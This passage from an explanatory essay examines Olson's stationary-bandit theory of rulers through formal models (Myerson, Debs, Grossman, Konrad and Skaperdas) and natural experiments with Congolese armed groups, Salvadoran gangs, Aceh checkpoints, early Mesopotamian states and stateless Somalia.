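Myerson's formulas give the amount such a ruler can credibly promise. Suppose the island yields 100 a year, a challenger arrives about once every five years with an equal force, and the ruler discounts the future at 5% a year. If he stops paying his captains, he keeps the full 100 a year until the next challenger defeats him, and his position is worth 400. If he pays them a total of W a year, he has an even chance of surviving each battle, and his position is worth (100 − W)/0.15. Paying them is better for him as long as W is below 40.

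The limit on what a ruler can credibly promise rises to nearly 48 if he is more patient, with a discount rate of 1%. It falls if he is more secure, because he keeps his promises only to people he may need. If challengers arrive only once in fifty years, the limit is about 14, and if they never arrive it is zero. Security therefore has the opposite effect from patience here, although both gave the ruler a reason for restraint in the confiscation example.

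The captains are also a small part of the population. In Myerson's model, the court protects the ruler's active supporters but excludes the peasants who pay for the island's government. Meng's *Accessing the State* similarly argued that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens his potential challengers. A parliament whose members have no such power may therefore protect nobody's property.

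### Growth that creates rivals

Debs (2010), in *Economic theories of dictatorship*, criticised Olson for assuming that a ruler's policies do not affect how long he lasts. This assumption makes it hard to explain the many modern dictators who stay in power for decades while their economies do badly. Debs suggested that some of them may survive because of their weak economies.

Suppose a ruler with a discount factor of 0.97 collects 10 a year and has a 0.95 chance of surviving each year. A railway would raise his income to 12 at no cost to him, but it would also enrich merchants and let his opponents travel, which would lower his chance of survival to 0.90. His position is worth 127 without the railway and 94 with it, so he refuses. He would accept the railway only if it raised his income by more than 60%.

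A less patient ruler would build the railway because he cares less about the years in power he might lose. With a discount factor of 0.8, his position is worth 42.9 with the railway and 41.7 without it. A long time horizon can make a ruler block an investment that threatens his position, although Olson expected it to make rulers invest in their countries.

Acemoglu and James Robinson made a similar argument about ruling elites in 2006. They expected elites to block new technologies and institutions when change would weaken their hold on power. Elites that faced strong competition, or almost none, had less reason to do so.

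In Debs's account, the danger to a dictator comes from inside the government, since other members of the government usually replace dictators. An official who runs a province well can take the credit and attract supporters. The dictator may therefore keep moving officials between short, uncertain postings, as rulers did in Mughal India, the Ottoman Empire and Mobutu's Zaire. An official who expects to leave soon has a strong incentive to take what he can, so even under a stationary bandit, provincial officials may act like roving bandits.

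Debs also found a reason for a dictator to waste resources. Citizens want to support an insider who would govern better, but they can't easily tell who would. If the dictator runs the economy well, only a capable insider has much to gain from replacing him, so a challenge is a sign of ability. If he wastes resources, even an incompetent insider would like his job, so citizens learn nothing from a challenge and have less reason to join it.

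Debs predicted that dictators would have good incentives when their military position was either very weak or very strong, and bad ones in between. He thought Mughal India fitted this pattern. It prospered under strong emperors, declined under Aurangzeb, who was caught up in costly wars, and seems to have done relatively well under the weaker emperors who followed him. One empire is weak evidence for a three-part pattern, especially since Europeans were gaining power there during the last period.

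The best answer to this objection is that stagnation can also endanger a ruler. A neighbouring ruler who builds railways can move troops on them, and a ruler who has kept his merchants poor will have less money for an army. Blocking growth is therefore safest for a ruler whose main enemies are at home.

Insecurity can also push up taxes. Suppose a ruler can collect 50 a year indefinitely, or take 70 this year from a harvest already in the barns and then only 40 a year because farmers plant less. He takes the 70 if b is below two-thirds. With a discount factor of 0.97, he does so if his chance of surviving the year is below about 69%. If the higher tax makes his subjects more willing to help his rivals, he becomes even less secure.

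This link can also work in the subjects' favour. If heavy taxes cause revolts, a ruler who wants to keep power has a reason to lower them, and a longer horizon strengthens that reason. In 1994, Herschel Grossman and Suk Jae Noh studied this kind of ruler, whose chance of survival depends partly on his own policies. But if Olson was right that ordinary people seldom revolt, rulers will worry more about generals and ministers than about taxpayers.

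### Loyal officials and able ones

A ruler who fears his ministers may prefer to appoint less able ones. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observed that dictators need good information to stay in power, yet almost always end up without it, "surrounded by loyal yet incompetent subordinates". In their account, the ministries and intelligence services meant to inform a dictator often have a structure that keeps him uninformed.

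In an earlier article (2011), the same two economists explained that an able minister can be dangerous because he is better at judging which plots will succeed. Suppose a ruler is vulnerable in one year out of twenty, and a plot has an 80% chance of success in that year and a 10% chance in any other. A minister who cannot tell the years apart faces an average chance of 13.5%, and he stays loyal because failure means death. An able minister waits for the vulnerable year and then joins the plotters, which adds 4 percentage points to the ruler's yearly risk of losing power.

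If a ruler has a discount factor of 0.97 and no other enemies, the able minister would have to more than double the ruler's income to be worth appointing. For a ruler with a discount factor of 0.8, an increase of 16% would be enough. The ruler who values the future more will therefore give up more income for loyalty, and his subjects live under the officials he chooses.

This weakens even the most modest claim about protection. A ruler may want to prevent a famine because it would ruin his tax base, and still do nothing because nobody competent is watching the harvest or nobody dares to report that it is failing. He is ignorant because the people who could inform him could also overthrow him, whereas Ma and Rubin's emperors stayed ignorant to reassure their officials.

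A ruler can sometimes avoid this choice. An engineer who is good at building canals is not much of a threat, and even an able foreigner or member of a despised minority may be unable to rule in his own name. A ruler can therefore use talented people in many jobs. The problem is worst in the army, the police and the intelligence services, where the skills that make someone useful also make him dangerous. These services also supply order, which Olson regarded as the main benefit a ruler provides to his subjects.

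### Paying to stay in power

A ruler with a long horizon values his throne more, so he will spend more to protect it. Suppose he has 10 units a year left after paying for public goods, and a 0.9 chance of surviving each year. Secret police would raise that chance to 0.95. With a discount factor of 0.97, he would pay up to 3.8 a year for them, or 38% of his surplus. With a discount factor of 0.8, he would pay at most 1.4 a year, and with 0.5, less than 0.5 a year.

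Myerson's formula leads to the same conclusion, because the value of holding office rises as the leader discounts the future less. Fear of what happens after losing office adds to the effect. Debs noted that dictators are much more likely than democratic leaders to go into exile, to prison or to their deaths after they lose office, so a dictator has his freedom and his life to protect as well as his income.

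In McGuire and Olson's model, the ruler already taxes at the revenue-maximising rate, so he can't fund the police by raising taxes and must pay for them with money he would otherwise have spent on palaces. But the police still harm his subjects by arresting and frightening them. If arresting a few harmless critics makes others afraid to organise, the ruler has reason to arrest them as well as the people plotting against him.

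Some of the ruler's subjects may still benefit. If the police raise his chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.95, b rises from 0.873 to 0.922. When seizure wastes half an estate, that increase is enough to make the ruler tax the farmer instead of robbing him. A landowner with no interest in politics might therefore be safer under a ruler with an effective secret police. A neighbour who prints pamphlets would be in more danger, and under the theory the ruler has no reason to care about that unless the neighbour also pays a lot of tax.

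### A ruler nobody can remove

Three of these four objections depend on the fear of losing power. If a ruler were perfectly secure, so that nothing he or anyone else did could remove him, he could let merchants grow rich, because they could not use their money against him. He could appoint the most capable ministers and leave successful governors in their provinces. He would not need secret police to protect his position, and he would have no reason to grab an extra share of this year's harvest before a rival did.

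The commitment problem would remain even for a perfectly secure ruler. He would have less reason to break his word in a crisis, because no war could threaten his throne, and in the confiscation example a discount factor of 0.97 would be enough for him to leave the farmer's estate alone. But the farmer would be safe only while the ruler gained more from taxing him than from seizing the estate. If the ruler became less patient, or found that his officials could run the estate nearly as well, nobody could stop him from taking it. The devices that made William III's promises more believable depended on other people's power to remove him or cut off his money, and nobody could remove this ruler. He would also still tax at the revenue-maximising rate.

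No actual ruler is secure in this sense. Even one without rivals grows old, and a childless king of eighty may plan only a few years ahead. Others are secure only because they have blocked growth, promoted loyal but mediocre officials and paid for a large police force. These measures have already harmed their subjects, and a perfectly secure ruler would not have needed them. Two rulers may each last thirty years, one because he had no serious enemies and the other because he spent those years weakening everyone who might become one. Olson's theory gives good reason to expect better government only from the first.

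## Natural experiments with armed groups, gangs and checkpoints

Armed groups and gangs can be better subjects than kings for testing Olson's theory, because they can lose a territory or a source of income within months while the same people stay in charge. In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control affects some people and not others, and researchers use the unaffected group to estimate what would have happened to the affected group without the event.

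Two of the most detailed studies are about the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. The central government has had little control over large parts of this region since the 1990s, and local militias, foreign rebels and units of the national army have all taxed people there illegally.

### Why armed groups settled at coltan mines

Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, asked when an armed group stops raiding and starts to tax. No government had kept the records he needed, so ten surveyors used residents' memories to reconstruct the histories of 239 villages and 411 mines back to 1995. The surveyors spent a week in each village, where they trained local "history specialists", interviewed six to eight households in private, and compared the accounts at a day-long meeting.

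He used a sudden change in the price of coltan, an ore needed for electronics. In 2000, Sony announced a new PlayStation for Christmas. Processing firms rushed to buy coltan, and the price rose from $90 to about $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Residents' memories of local prices were very unreliable, so he used American prices, which Congolese armed groups could do little to influence.

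Porters carry coltan out of the mines in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so a man with a gun can stand on the path and tax each bag. Gold is much harder to tax because a miner may find less than a gram in a day, and he can hide it.

When the price of coltan rose, armed groups took control of coltan mines, taxed the ore as it left and protected the people who dug it. This happened mainly at mines near airports, where traders could fly the ore out. When the price of gold rose, especially after 2006, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived and miners spent their earnings, on average ten hours' walk from the mines. They sold permits to work in the mines, introduced poll taxes and market taxes, and set up tax offices and courts.

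This is what we would expect if an armed group protects whatever it can tax. But the same motive can also lead a group to abandon people. The high coltan price led armed groups to dismantle the tax offices and courts they ran in villages near coltan mines. Sánchez de la Sierra's explanation is that the groups had limited resources and could earn more by taxing ore. The villagers had done nothing to become less valuable to the groups, which had found a better source of income, as a government does when it discovers oil.

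### Who benefited

Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare by assets, weddings and migration. When mineral prices rose, these measures improved significantly more in places with a stationary bandit, but only if the bandit belonged to a popular militia or the Congolese army rather than an outside armed group.

Militias might have chosen villages that were going to prosper anyway, so he used a peace agreement that removed particular groups from particular places at a known time. This makes it more likely that the militias and army units caused the improvement.

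Pure self-interest could explain the result for outside groups, because a bandit can raise output by keeping thieves away and then take the whole increase. It does not explain why people did better under militias, which had the same opportunity to take the increase. In Sánchez de la Sierra's model, an armed group cares about both its revenue and the population's welfare, and some groups care more about welfare than others.

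Militiamen may have cared about villagers who were their relatives and neighbours. They may also have needed those villagers for recruits, food and information, which would have given the villagers some bargaining power. Only the first motive could apply to a ruler who comes from the local population but no longer needs its help.

The finding about the army is less certain. An earlier summary of the research, *On the origins of the state* (2017), reported welfare gains only under local militias. Many army units in the region ran protection rackets, so their soldiers were not ordinary public servants. But the army had absorbed fighters from local self-defence groups after the peace agreement, and some of them may have had ties to the people they taxed.

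### When a rebel group could no longer tax

The coltan study explains where armed groups settle, but it is a poor test of how a group's time horizon affects the way it rules. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues pointed out in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (2025) that a valuable mine also attracts rivals. A group that settles there may therefore expect to lose the mine sooner.

Henn and colleagues studied the FDLR, a rebel group descended from the Rwandan soldiers and militiamen who carried out the 1994 genocide. Its members had weak ties to the Congolese population, so affection probably doesn't explain any restraint they showed. From 2005 the group controlled most of Basile, a chiefdom of about 3,100 square kilometres in South Kivu province. It collected a poll tax in 94% of its villages there and road tolls in 83%, and it ran its own courts. The average household paid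 the group about $65 a year, an estimated 7% to 11% of household income.

In some places, village chiefs had invited the FDLR to provide security. It sent five or six fighters to each village and replaced them every week. The FDLR taxed these villages as a stationary bandit, but residents of three of them recalled that it also raided villages farther away, as a roving bandit would, and brought back cows, goats and clothes.

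It is less clear how well the FDLR protected the people it taxed. In 2007 and 2008, armed groups of any kind attacked FDLR villages in 6% of village-years, against 13% in the comparison villages, but with so few villages this difference could easily be due to chance. The FDLR's villages were remote, and none had a road that cars could use, which may have kept other raiders away. In the team's earlier working paper, *On the Ends of the State* (2021), residents considered security provision effective in only 22% of FDLR villages, compared with 38% elsewhere. Residents may reasonably have hesitated to call themselves secure with the FDLR guarding them.

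In March 2009, about 22,000 Congolese soldiers and 8,000 United Nations troops began an operation called Kimia II to drive the group out. They faced at most 4,000 fighters, who left the Basile villages without a battle and moved to camps in the nearby Itombwe forest. The government had launched the operation as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so events in Basile do not explain its timing. The army then failed to secure many of the villages it had taken, so the rebels could still come back at night, although they could no longer live there and collect taxes.

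Henn and colleagues compared 18 villages that the FDLR had controlled with 175 others, before and after the operation. The yearly chance that the FDLR would attack one of its former villages rose by 24 percentage points, from a base of 7%. Most of this increase came from attacks to steal goods, whose yearly chance rose by 22 points from a base of 4%. In the working paper, the estimated increase in pillage was 350%. The raids lasted for four or five years, until the army gained firmer control and the rebels moved away.

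Attacks by other armed groups did not show a similar increase. The raiders mostly avoided villages where soldiers were present, and they singled out richer households, often using informers. They did not especially target people with links to the government or the militias. This makes it unlikely that they were mainly taking revenge or trying to recapture territory. In interviews, 22 FDLR members described 51 attacks and gave pillage as the motive for 42 of them.

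Villagers might have exaggerated the attacks, but to explain the whole increase, residents of 24% of the former FDLR villages would have had to invent an attack each year. A public database of conflict events also showed an increase. The main weakness is that all 18 villages were in one chiefdom and experienced the same operation, so the evidence is closer to one detailed case than to 18 separate ones.

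### What the villagers gained and lost

After the operation, households paid about $27 a year less in taxes, down from $67. Congolese officials now informally collected most of the remaining taxes. Average losses to theft rose by only about $3.50 a year, because most villages escaped a raid in any given year. Altogether, armed men took about $24 a year less from each household.

As a result, the villagers suffered much more violence. A village's yearly chance of a kidnapping rose by 23 percentage points from 6%. The raiders usually kidnapped people to make them carry stolen goods. The chance of plunder rose by 20 points from 7%, and the chance of rape by 12 points from 4%. The number of villages reporting deaths did not change significantly. The FDLR had taxed villagers heavily, but they had less reason to fear raids by its fighters while it could tax them.

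Henn and colleagues also calculated when taxing a village would pay better than plundering it. The average raid brought in goods worth $5,465. The average village paid $17,902 a year in tax, or about $1,490 a month. If plundering a village would end all future taxation there, rebels who expect to keep taxing it for at least 3.7 months earn more by not plundering it.

That is the shortest time horizon that could give them a reason to hold back. If a raid reduced later taxes by only a tenth, they would gain by holding back only if they expected to collect taxes for more than three years. The ruler in the confiscation example had to make the same comparison.

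The revenue figures are also uncertain. The working paper reported that the FDLR collected about $500 a year per village in poll tax and $83 from pillage. The published version gives a poll tax of about $44 per household, or nearly $12,000 for an average village of 268 households. Both figures are for the poll tax alone, so other taxes cannot explain the difference. The published figures are the better ones to use, but the gap matters because at $500 a year, a village's tax would take almost eleven years to equal the proceeds of one average raid.

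### A shorter future or no income

Henn and colleagues concluded that Kimia II led the FDLR to plunder because the rebels no longer had a stake in the villages' future. But the operation also took away the taxes the rebels were living on, and men who need food may start stealing regardless of what they think about the future.

In a simplified version of their model, a bandit can take a cow now or leave it to breed. Suppose an untouched herd grows by 20% a year, his discount factor is 0.97, and p is his chance of being able to collect anything next year. He leaves the herd alone if 0.97 × p × 1.2 is greater than 1, so p must be above about 0.86. A ruler who expects an army to expel him next month has a low p. A ruler the army expelled last month also has a low p, but he has lost this month's taxes too.

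A cleaner test would need a group that could still tax its villages but had learned it must leave in six months. If its members began plundering before they left, their shorter horizon would be the likely reason. Some interviewees described this kind of plunder. One member of an armed group said that when his side knew it was about to lose a village, it stole as much as it could, because a bandit is "only your friend if he gets something out of it". Other FDLR members talked mainly about survival after the operation and said that pillage was their only remaining option.

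To separate the two explanations, Henn and colleagues reasoned that if the rebels were simply short of money, attacks should have increased everywhere. Attacks increased only in villages from which the FDLR was taking something no more than once a year. This counts against a general rise in raiding, but rebels who were simply short of money would probably have raided the same villages. By 2011 the group had lost 90% of its villages in Basile, so nearly all of them were now in this category. The rebels had no need to raid villages they could still tax, and the ones they had lost were close to their forest camps, with informers and relatives by marriage still living there.

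An earlier peace deal in the same region, the Sun City agreement, suggests that income mattered a good deal. Several armed groups gave up territory in return for places in the national army, and the government's share of the villages they had controlled rose from under 10% to 40% within three years. These groups also lost the prospect of taxing those villages, but their attacks there fell by about 7 percentage points relative to other places.

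The comparison is imperfect, because these were different groups in an earlier period and some of their men later mutinied. New armed groups also multiplied after the agreement, perhaps because rebellion had proved to be a way to get a government job. Still, losing a territory did not lead these fighters to plunder it when they could earn a living elsewhere. Kimia II is therefore good evidence that armed men treat people better while they can tax them regularly, but weaker evidence that a long horizon restrains them.

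### Gangs that keep order to keep the police away

An armed group can also keep order for reasons that have little to do with taxing residents. In Medellín, Colombia, gang leaders told Lessing, Blattman and colleagues that they governed neighbourhoods to protect their drug profits from the police. The police have less reason to come to an orderly street with loyal residents, so they make fewer arrests and seize fewer drugs.

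The researchers tested this with a 1987 change to the city's internal borders, which left some blocks closer to state security forces than others for the next three decades. Because the gangs had not chosen these borders, the researchers could compare gangs on either side of them. Over time, the gangs closer to the state governed their neighbourhoods more, mainly where they could make the most money from drugs.

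Olson's ruler stops a robbery because the victim pays him taxes. A drug gang may stop one to keep the victim from calling the police, so it can have a reason to protect even residents who pay it nothing. But that reason depends on a stronger authority nearby. If the gang drove all officers out of Medellín, it would no longer need to keep residents from calling the police, although it might still want to tax those residents.

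The finding also suggests that sending more police to a neighbourhood could encourage gangs to govern it. It does not show whether residents were better off, since a gang that settles disputes and punishes thieves may also punish people who talk to the police.

### A truce between gangs

An armed ruler whose income depends on the people in his territory might treat them better once he no longer has to fight rivals for control. A gang truce in El Salvador let researchers examine this. In 2015 the country had 103 murders per 100,000 people, the highest rate in the world, largely because two gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, were fighting over areas where they could extort money from businesses. On 26 March 2016, their leaders unexpectedly announced that they would respect each other's territory, and they set up a 12-member committee to settle disputes. Homicides fell by nearly half over the next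 three months and stayed near that level through 2019.

*Market Structure and Extortion*, by Brown, Montero and colleagues, uses the records of a large wholesaler that delivered food, medicines and other goods across the country. When a gang stopped one of its trucks, the driver had to call the company's security team, which confirmed the demand with the gang and recorded the payment. The records cover more than 50,000 payments between 2012 and 2019, averaging about $8 each.

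The pact should have made little difference where one gang was already in control. Brown and colleagues therefore used areas where a single gang committed nearly all the homicides as a comparison for areas where the gangs had been competing. After the pact, payments in the contested areas rose by 20% to 25% relative to the others, and by 35% in the more developed areas.

The wholesaler kept delivering and charged its customers more. The pact raised the retail price of medicines by 8%, and hospital visits for chronic illnesses that require regular medication rose by 9%. For most residents, the fall in murders probably outweighed the rise in prices, but the pact harmed the health of some people who were already ill.

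In Brown and colleagues' model, two gangs each choose how hard to fight and how much to extort. If they are evenly matched, each controls half the market and makes a profit of

¼ · e(α − βe) − φhe

Here e is the extortion charged on each unit of goods, and h is the violence a gang uses against its rival. α is the size of demand, β is how much less customers buy as prices rise, and φ is the cost of fighting and collecting at the same time.

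Without fighting, h is zero and each gang charges α/2β, the rate that brings in the most money. With fighting, it charges a lower rate, (α − 4φh)/2β. With α = 3, β = 15 and φ = 1, values from the paper's simulation, the gangs charge 0.067 while fighting and 0.1 after a truce. Extortion rises by half, each gang's profit more than doubles, and the wholesaler sells a quarter less. These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate what happened in El Salvador, where the wholesaler did not cut its deliveries.

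The result depends on the last term of the formula, φhe, which makes each dollar of extortion harder to collect during a war. This is plausible because gangs have a limited number of members and collecting money is harder on a dangerous street. If fighting didn't make collection harder, a truce would leave the extortion rate unchanged. Brown and colleagues found that gangs made more threats after the pact, which supports the idea that they had shifted effort from fighting each other to collecting money.

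The gangs' rivalry held extortion down only because fighting got in the way of collecting. The wholesaler had to pay whichever gang controlled the street, so neither gang could win its business by demanding less, as a shop can by cutting prices.

When taxpayers can choose whom to pay, competition between rulers can limit how much they take, even without violence. The NDC-R, a Congolese armed group that controlled 108 villages in 2017, charged businesses a 10% turnover tax. Sánchez de la Sierra reported that the group set this rate to compete with the Congolese state's.

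The Salvadoran records come from one large company with a professional security team, which may have had more room to negotiate than a small shopkeeper. The gangs also chose when to make their pact, possibly in response to harsher enforcement the government was considering. Brown and colleagues found no difference in violence trends between the two kinds of area before the pact, and their result held when they accounted for other government policies.

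Only the change in 2016 showed that competition between gangs had been keeping extortion payments down. A simple comparison between places would have suggested the opposite. Extortion was higher where gangs competed more, probably because gangs fight hardest over the most profitable neighbourhoods.

### Many checkpoints on one road

Benjamin Olken and Patrick Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, studied truck drivers in the Indonesian province of Aceh who had to pay many extorters on the same trip. Surveyors rode with the drivers on 304 trips and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to soldiers, police and weigh station attendants. Each checkpoint had a local monopoly because drivers had to pass it to finish their journey. The men at each one decided what to demand without considering how much the others would lose if high demands discouraged traffic.

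Suppose 100 trucks would make a trip if it were free, and one truck drops out for every extra dollar of tolls. If one commander controls the whole road, he earns the most by charging $50. If there are n independent checkpoints, each raises its toll until a further increase would lose as much from missing trucks as it gains from the remaining ones, and each ends up charging $100/(n + 1).

| Independent checkpoints | Toll at each | Total toll per trip | Trips | Total collected |
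|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 | 50 | $2,500 |
| 2 | $33 | $67 | 33 | $2,222 |
| 4 | $20 | $80 | 20 | $1,600 |
| 9 | $10 | $90 | 10 | $900 |

With nine checkpoints, drivers pay much more per trip and the extorters collect much less in total. Drivers and extorters would both do better under a single commander, because he would lose the full $50 when a truck stayed home, while each of the nine checkpoints loses only $10. This is Olson's argument for an encompassing interest, applied to one road.

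Olken and Barron could test the idea because the government withdrew many soldiers and police from Aceh after a 2005 peace agreement with separatist rebels, leaving fewer checkpoints. If one commander had been setting the total and dividing it among his men, the remaining checkpoints would have raised their tolls enough to collect the same total from each truck. If the checkpoints were acting independently, the toll at each one should have risen while the total fell, as in the table when nine checkpoints become four. Olken and Barron found the second pattern.

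The surveyors could observe only trips that took place, so they could not count the trips that tolls had prevented. If tolls deterred few drivers, independent checkpoints did less damage to trade than the table suggests.

El Salvador was different because, as Brown and colleagues noted, a truck there generally paid for permission to make a delivery and could often drive through an area for free if it was not stopping. The amount a gang demanded depended little on how many other payments the truck made on its route. The gangs had been fighting over the same streets, while the checkpoints in Aceh took money from the same trucks one after another.

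### What a monopoly changes

Removing rivals therefore has a more predictable effect on violence than on extraction. Murders fell in El Salvador when the gangs stopped competing for territory, and violence rose in Basile when the FDLR lost its villages to an army that could not protect them. In both places, people paid armed men more when control was more settled. Households in Basile had paid about $24 more a year under the FDLR, and Salvadoran businesses paid more after the pact.

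When several extorters collect from the same people, a single ruler who replaces them has a reason to take less than they did together, because he bears the whole loss when trade declines. He will still charge as much as he profitably can, and if his rivals had been too busy fighting to collect much, his subjects may pay more than before.

A ruler also has to control his own men. The soldiers and police on the road in Aceh all worked for the Indonesian government, so in one sense the province had a single ruler. Drivers still paid at every checkpoint, because the men who stopped them kept the money and had no stake in how much was left for the next checkpoint.

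## Early states and stateless societies: is any ruler better than none?

People without a ruler still grow food, though McGuire and Olson assumed that people without public order produce nothing. They hide the food, build walls and keep watch at night. These precautions are wasteful, and thieves still get some of the harvest. But people gain from a ruler only if they lose less to him than they did to the thieves and the precautions.

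### How bad anarchy has to be

Grossman (2002), in *Make us a king*, modelled a society in which everyone chooses to be a producer or a robber, whichever leaves them better off. Producers divide their resources between producing and guarding. A number θ measures how good robbers are at taking what producers have guarded.

In anarchy, people turn to robbery until it pays no better than honest work, which happens when there are θ robbers for every producer. Everyone then consumes this fraction of what a producer could make in a world without theft:

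1/(1 + θ)²

Producers guard their farms too little because each ignores how better-guarded farms would lead some robbers to take up farming. A government can make everyone guard slightly more, so that robbery is no longer worthwhile and the robbers go to work. If the government wants only to help producers, they keep 1/(1 + θ).

A selfish king also stops robbery, because robbers pay no tax. But he takes as much as he can without driving his subjects into robbery, which leaves each producer with

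[√(θ(1 + θ)) − θ] / [1 + θ + √(θ(1 + θ))]

The table gives the results for four values of θ.

| Effectiveness of robbery (θ) | Robbers in anarchy, share of population | Producer keeps in anarchy | Producer keeps under a selfish king | Producer keeps under a government that serves producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 64% | 17% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 12% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 6% | 6% | 25% |
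| 5 | 83% | 3% | 4% | 17% |

The king makes producers better off only if more than about three-quarters of the population would otherwise live by robbery (θ above about 3). When θ is 1, he abolishes robbery and raises total output from 25% to 29% of its potential, but producers keep only half as much as they did in anarchy.

In this model, a subject can escape taxes only by becoming a robber. The king can therefore tax very heavily when robbery brings in little, but when it brings in a lot he has to leave producers more or they will turn to robbery.

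The threshold of 3 is not an estimate for any real society. Grossman left out several things that would make the king look better, including more efficient ways of guarding people collectively, other public goods, and subjects who evade taxes or revolt. He also left out wars between states, which would make the king look worse. But the model shows that a ruler can end crime and increase output while making his subjects poorer.

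Moselle and Polak (2001) reached a similar conclusion in *A Model of a Predatory State*. In their model, a ruler who becomes able to protect his subjects also changes their taxes, which can leave them with less than before. Output can fall below its level under anarchy or organised banditry. In Grossman's description of the model, the state has a special power to harm robbers, and producers gain only if this power is neither too small nor too large. A weak state cannot stop the robbers, while a very strong one can take too much itself.

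An earlier version of Moselle and Polak's paper extended this pessimistic result to a king with a long reign, so a ruler's patience does not necessarily solve the problem. They thought a corrupt state that makes side deals with bandits was especially harmful.

### Lords who fight over peasants

*The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) also starts with peasants and bandits. In its simplest example, a peasant who spends a share x of his effort protecting his crop keeps a share x of it. He does best by spending half his effort on protection, which leaves him with a quarter of what he could have produced in safety.

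A ruler can hire guards and end banditry completely, but he can also use the guards to collect tribute. Suppose peasants who spend a share x of their effort protecting their crop can keep x of it from bandits but only x² of it from the ruler. Under the ruler, they would spend two-thirds of their effort on protection and end up with 4/27 of their potential output, or about 15%. With bandits and no ruler they would end up with 25%, so the ruler makes them about 40% poorer.

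If the ruler is no better at taking crops than the bandits were, peasants are exactly as well off as in anarchy, and he keeps the whole gain from protecting them. That profit attracts other lords. Peasants in this model are tied to the land, so a lord cannot win them over by asking for less tribute and has to hire warriors to take them by force.

In a simplified version of the model, competition among lords quickly uses up the gains. If tribute worth 100 is at stake and each lord's share equals his share of all the warriors, two lords will spend a total of 50 on warriors, four will spend 75, and ten will spend 90. In the full model, new lords keep appearing as long as a lord lives better than a peasant. Eventually the lords, warriors and guards consume almost everything that bandits used to take, and output is barely higher than in anarchy.

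The lords in this model have all settled down, as Olson's bandit does, but they spend the gains from order on keeping each other out.

Peasants would do best in small communities that organised their own defence. But, as Olson also argued, such cooperation works well only in small groups, and a small community has trouble holding off a lord's army. In one example with two rival lords, members of such a community have to spend half their effort on defence against outsiders and would live better under a lord.

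Konrad and Skaperdas found no example in which such a community could survive among predatory states, although they did not rule one out. They mentioned the city-states of early Mesopotamia, ancient Greece and late medieval Italy as possible historical exceptions.

The fact that nearly all farming societies came to have rulers does not mean that people were better off with them, though Olson's readers might draw that conclusion. Grossman pointed out that a society without a state is easy to conquer, so its people may want a king because their neighbours have one. Everyone could be worse off as a result, just as two countries can both lose from an arms race.

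### How the earliest governments began

Economists have also used early Mesopotamia to test whether people first formed governments to cooperate or strong men imposed them. The Euphrates and the Tigris in southern Iraq have changed course suddenly six times since 5000 BCE. In *The Economic Origins of Government*, Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023) used archaeological records to compare places that lost their river with places that did not.

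Farmers beside a river could irrigate their own fields. When the river moved away, they needed canals, which no single household could build. Without water the land produced little, so it was also worth much less to anyone hoping to tax the farmers. Governments should therefore have been less likely to appear in these places if they began as extraction, and more likely if they began as cooperation.

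Allen and colleagues found that after a river moved away, people formed states, built canals and paid tribute. They argued that the first governments coordinated the work of extended households. This is good evidence against the idea that every early state began with a bandit who settled where the harvest was rich.

The finding is easier to reconcile with Olson's view that small groups can agree to provide order. A few household heads planning a canal are a small group, even if hundreds of people dig it.

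The evidence about motives is indirect. Archaeologists can find a canal, but they can't easily tell whether the people who dug it did so willingly or were forced. A far-sighted bandit might have organised the canal himself, because whoever controlled the water could make farmers pay for it. Even if the first governments were cooperative, farmers who depended on a canal would have found it hard to leave when a later ruler demanded more.

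Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The Origin of the State*, found evidence for the extractive account. They argued that the rise of rulers depended more on whether crops were easy to seize than on whether farming produced a surplus to support them, as the conventional theory holds. Grain ripens at a known time and keeps for months in storage, so a tax collector knows when to come and what to look for. Cassava is harder to tax because it can stay in the ground until somebody wants to eat it and rots soon after harvest.

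Using several datasets that span thousands of years, Mayshar and colleagues found that growing cereals led to more hierarchical societies, but they did not find a similar effect for productive land. Societies that relied on roots and tubers had about as little hierarchy as societies that did not farm. This supports Olson's assumption that rulers go where they can collect taxes, as armed groups in Congo did when the price of coltan rose.

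However, grain is also easier for ordinary robbers to steal. In Grossman's model, switching from cassava to grain would raise θ, which makes anarchy worse and a king more useful. Grain farmers may therefore have had rulers because they were easy to tax, because they badly needed protection, or both. Neither study measured whether people lived better after a government appeared.

The two findings are compatible. Farmers in southern Iraq grew cereals before and after the rivers moved, so cereals cannot explain why some of them formed states when they did. But cereals may help explain why states appeared in Mesopotamia and not in places where people lived on roots.

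### Protective groups in the laboratory

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people without a state would form associations to protect themselves, and that a state could grow out of these associations. Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2009) tested part of this idea in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*. They gave volunteers a commodity that they could use to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves. Participants could form groups and pool what they had in the main version of the experiment, but not in the other version.

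Groups did not make people more cooperative and may have made conflict worse. One plausible reason is that a group can use its pooled resources to attack its neighbours as easily as to defend its members.

The experiment gives reason to doubt that order will emerge whenever people are free to organise. It does not show that a ruler would have done better, since no one in it had the power to tax everyone. The volunteers also lacked the relatives, elders and shared customs that usually restrain people in actual stateless societies.

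### Somalia before and after 1991

It is hard to learn much by comparing poor stateless places with richer countries that have governments. Moselle and Polak argued that poverty may cause statelessness, because a bandit has little reason to set up a state where there is little to tax. A country that loses its government offers a better comparison.

General Siad Barre ruled Somalia from 1969 until his government collapsed in 1991. Leeson (2007), in *Better off stateless*, compared 18 indicators of development from the last years of Barre's rule, 1985–90, with figures for 2000–05, when the country had no effective central government. Nearly all had improved. People lived longer, fewer infants died, and many more people had telephones and radios, but literacy and school enrolment fell. Leeson concluded that Barre's government had harmed Somalis more than it had helped them.

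The improvements might have happened anyway, since medicine and telephones spread through much of the world in those years. Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh, in *Somalia after state collapse*, tried to account for this by comparing Somalia with other African countries. They found that its relative economic performance had improved without a state, although the country was still poor. They also warned that African statistics were often unreliable and that Somalia's might be especially so.

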